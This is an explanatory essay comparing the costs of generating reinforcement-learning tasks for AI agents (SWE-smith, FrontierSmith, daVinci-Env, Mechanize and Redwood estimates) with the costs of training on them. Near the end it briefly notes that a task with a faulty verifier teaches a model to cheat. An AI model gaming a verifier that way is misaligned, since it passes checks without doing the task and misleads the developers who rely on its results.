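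In SWE-smith, bugs that cost more to generate were not consistently better for training. Having a model undo a real pull request cost 5.53 cents per candidate, and 34% of the candidates were usable, so each usable bug cost about 16 cents. Bugs generated by a script cost almost nothing and trained a model about as well. Bugs inserted by a model cost about 0.7 cents each and trained it worse than either of the other two kinds.

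The solutions cost far more than the tasks. To get examples for a model to imitate, Yang and colleagues had stronger models make 17,906 attempts at 8,686 of the tasks, with a limit of $2 per attempt. That could have cost up to $36,000, about 26 times as much as the whole task collection.

Other papers measure cost differently. *GUI-GENESIS* (2026) describes a system that builds simulated apps for agents that operate graphical programs. It made 1,118 environments for $302.12, or 27 cents each. About 17% failed the system's own check but stayed in the set, so each environment that passed cost about 33 cents. *CrossEnv* (2026) reports using about 4,000 tokens per candidate task, a number that fell as the collection grew because new tasks reused existing environments.

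Wu and colleagues measured tokens instead of dollars. The four methods they compared, including Envs-FORGE, each used 2.27 to 2.88 million tokens to produce 100 checked terminal tasks, or about 23,000 to 29,000 tokens per task. Even at $15 per million tokens, a high price for text that the model mostly reads, a task would cost at most 43 cents. The highest total, 2.88 million for Envs-FORGE, looks like a misprint, because Wu and colleagues' figures for tokens read and written add up to 2.48 million. Neither total appears to include the tokens the model uses to attempt each seed task, a step Envs-FORGE needs in order to choose a change.

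At the other extreme, *daVinci-Env* (2026) reports a budget of $891,000 for about 45,000 software tasks, or $19.66 each, of which $19.08 paid for GPUs, the chips that run language models. Storage alone cost 29 cents per task, about ten times the full price of a SWE-smith task. SWE-smith needs little storage because all the bugs in a project share one installation. Having a model attempt the *daVinci-Env* tasks and those in another collection, so that tasks could be selected by difficulty, cost about $576,000 more. The total was more than $1.47 million, or about $32 per task, which is still far below the price of the cheapest human-made tasks.

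### An estimate for FrontierSmith

FrontierSmith's settings allow a rough estimate of its cost. Each of four rounds starts with 1,000 seeds, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 writes ten solutions to every mutated problem that passes the first filter. If each seed yields one problem and the filter rejects none, Sonnet writes 40,000 solutions. FrontierSmith keeps 200 problems, so that is 200 solutions per problem kept.

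If each solution takes 10,000 tokens, including the reasoning, and output tokens cost $15 per million, a solution costs 15 cents. All 40,000 solutions then cost $6,000, or $30 per problem kept. That figure would fall to $15 if the first filter rejected half the problems, or rise to $60 if solutions took 20,000 tokens.

That leaves out several steps. Writing and filtering 4,000 mutations would add about $3 per problem kept, at 5,000 tokens per step and the same price. The judge's comparisons of solutions would add a little more. The agents that write test inputs and verifiers are harder to price, because He and colleagues don't say how long the agents' sessions are. If the agents cost $5 per candidate, they would add $10 per problem if 200 of 400 candidates survived, or $50 if only 10% did, as He and colleagues also report.

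Together these come to about $40 to $80 per problem. At $50 each, the full set of 200 would cost $10,000, compared with $40,000 to $400,000 at the prices Barber and Denain heard.

The estimate also excludes the cost of building the pipeline. Four weeks of one engineer's time at $100 an hour would cost $16,000, which adds $80 per problem if the pipeline produces 200 problems but only $1.60 if it produces 10,000. At 200 problems, the total is about $130 each, not far below the cheapest human-made tasks.

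He and colleagues base their claim that synthesis can largely replace expert curation on training results, not on a comparison of costs. The estimate supports the claim on price, but it treats the seeds as free, although they come from a large collection of human-written problems. Anyone working in a field without such a collection would also have to pay for the seeds.

Most of the estimated cost comes from problems that the system throws away. Without the filters, the system would need ten solutions per problem instead of 200, and sampling would cost $1.50 per problem instead of $30. The smaller model got about 77% of its gain from unfiltered problems, so the filters cost about $5,700 for the rest. The filters are a better investment if a developer trains several models on the same problems.

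### What it costs to train on a task

The 2025 survey *Agentic Software Issue Resolution with Large Language Models* separates the one-off cost of making a task runnable from the recurring cost of running it for every rollout. In reinforcement learning, a model may attempt each task dozens or hundreds of times, so the recurring cost can be much larger.

He and colleagues trained their smaller model on eight A100 GPUs for a day and a half (288 GPU-hours) and their larger model on 32 H200s for the same time (1,152 GPU-hours). That is 1.4 and 5.8 GPU-hours per generated problem. The *daVinci-Env* budget works out to about $7 per GPU-hour if each of its 64 machines had eight GPUs. At that price, the two runs cost about $2,000 and $8,100, or $10 and $40 per problem. The estimate for the smaller model is probably too high, because the A100 is an older chip. In runs this short, each problem cost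 more to generate than to train on.

Large labs may be in the opposite position. In *Cheap RL tasks will waste compute*, Erdil, Barnett and Besiroglu (2025) argue that labs should pay much more for each task. They wrote the essay for their company, Mechanize, which Kourabi and Patel list as a seller of environments, so they would benefit if labs took the advice.

Their calculation starts with the price of Grok 4, a model from Elon Musk's company xAI, which was $15 per million output tokens. They treat this as the cost of the computing, because a company could have sold the same computing to customers. They estimated that attempts at the hardest training tasks took about 100,000 tokens in August 2025. Since lengths were growing about fivefold a year, they expected 500,000 a year later. With 64 rollouts per task, one training run costs

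$$500{,}000 \times 64 \times \frac{\$15}{1{,}000{,}000} = \$480$$

per task. If a lab uses each task in five runs, the total is $2,400. Paying $100 for a task and then spending $2,400 on training with it, they argue, is like putting cheap tires on a Ferrari. They predicted that within about a year, labs would pay a few thousand dollars per task and move away from procedurally generated ones.

The $2,400 depends mainly on the length of the attempts and the price of tokens. Newer measurements of length are much lower than 500,000 tokens. *OriGent* (November 2026), a paper on training agents for hardware engineering, compares three collections of tasks using the same model, GLM-5.3. The median successful attempt generated 56,800 tokens on the hardware tasks and 25,800 and 17,700 on the two software collections. With these lengths and the same $15 token price, Mechanize's formula gives $273,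 $124 and $85 per task over five runs.

Those figures are probably too low for the hardest tasks. Failed attempts can be longer than successful ones, and the formula doesn't include the history that agents reread at every turn. Rereading costs less per token than writing, but an extra dollar per attempt would add $320 over five runs of 64 attempts.

Token prices vary even more. *LOGIGEN* (2026), a paper on a system for generating agent tasks, uses ¥3 (about 44 cents) per million output tokens as a standard price for openly available models. At that price, Mechanize's 32 million tokens cost $14 per run instead of $480. A lab training its own best model can sell those tokens for much more, but that price includes profit, so it overstates the lab's computing costs. Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden* argues that the cost of reaching any fixed level of ability drops quickly.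 Labs keep moving to stronger models, though, so they don't get the full benefit.

Redwood Research's *Trust me bro, just one more RL scale up* (2025) gives a lower estimate for hard software tasks. It assumes 100 to 1,000 rollouts at $0.10 to $1 each, or $10 to $1,000 per task. Mechanize's 320 rollouts (five runs of 64) are well within Redwood's range, so the estimates differ in the cost of a rollout, which Mechanize puts at $7.50. At $15 per million tokens, the attempts measured in *OriGent* cost $0.27 to $0.85 each, which is within Redwood's range for one rollout.

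A commenter on Redwood Research's post thought the estimate was too low by a factor of ten or a hundred, because a run might have 100 steps with 100 rollouts each. But those 10,000 rollouts would usually cover many tasks. The runs by He and colleagues, for example, probably had only 32 rollouts per problem.

Redwood's post says that labs should spend a lot on environments, perhaps about as much per environment as they spend on training with it. It estimates that $1 billion could buy 10 million environments at $100 each or 100,000 at $10,000 each. But it doubts that better environments will suddenly speed up AI progress. It argues that they had probably driven a substantial part of the progress since late 2024, so the existing trend already included such gains and further ones would mostly sustain it.

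The post also argued that models weren't close to building good environments mostly on their own. That no longer holds, at least for software, because by 2026 Xiaomi's agents were building thousands of useful tasks for CodeMidas.

Mechanize's forecast has only partly held up. The prices Barber and Denain heard in early 2026 were mostly below the few thousand dollars it predicted, although the year wasn't over. Companies such as Alibaba and Reflection AI still use generated tasks in large numbers. Spending on environments is also far below spending on computing. Anthropic reportedly discussed spending more than $1 billion on environments in a year, while Barber and Denain cite a projection of about $19 billion for OpenAI's research computing in 2026.

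If training on a task costs $2,400, it makes sense to spend more on the task's quality, but the argument doesn't show that the money has to go to experts. A developer could generate a problem for $50 and spend another $200 on an agent to attack its verifier, a model from a second family to check its wording, and test attempts by the model being trained.

### When the cheaper task is the better buy

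A developer with a fixed budget wants the most learning per dollar, counting both the task and the training. Let $p$ be the price of a task, $c$ the cost of training on it over its lifetime, and $v$ what the model learns from it. The generated task ($g$) is the better purchase than the human-made one ($h$) when

$$\frac{v_g}{v_h} > \frac{p_g + c}{p_h + c}$$

The table uses costs of $50 for a generated task and $1,000 for a human-made one. The last column shows what fraction of a human-made task's value a generated task must have to be worth buying.

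| Training cost per task | Basis | Value needed |
|---|---|---|
| $10 | He and colleagues' smaller model | 6% |
| $40 | He and colleagues' larger model | 9% |
| $273 | Mechanize's formula, *OriGent*'s hardware tasks | 25% |
| $2,400 | Mechanize's own figure | 72% |

For a university group training a small model, almost any working generated task is worth buying. At Mechanize's figure, a generated task that teaches three quarters as much as an expert's is slightly better value, but one that teaches half as much isn't. The generated problems in He et al. did about as well as human-made ones or better, which would make them worth buying in every row of the table, but they were tested only in short runs with models far weaker than a leading lab's.

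The same formula shows when it is worth paying a person to check generated tasks. Engineers who repaired or retired 480 tasks in the benchmark SWE-bench Pro V2 spent about 50 minutes on each, which would cost $84 at $100 an hour. At that price, a review pays for itself if it makes the task 2.4 times as valuable when training costs $10 per task, but only 3.4% more valuable when training costs $2,400. A large lab should therefore have people review its generated tasks, even if it doesn't pay people to write any.

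The formula assumes that every task teaches the model something useful and that the values of tasks add up. A task with a faulty verifier can have negative value because the model learns to cheat from it, so it isn't worth using even if it's free. The values also don't add up if the tasks are too similar, as ten thousand variations on polyomino packing would be.

Hiring experts is still better when a developer needs only a few tasks in a field with no closed-ended tasks to mutate. Fifty tasks on a specialized kind of legal work would cost $10,000 to $100,000 at the usual prices. An engineer could spend months building a generator for them and would still need a lawyer to check the answers.
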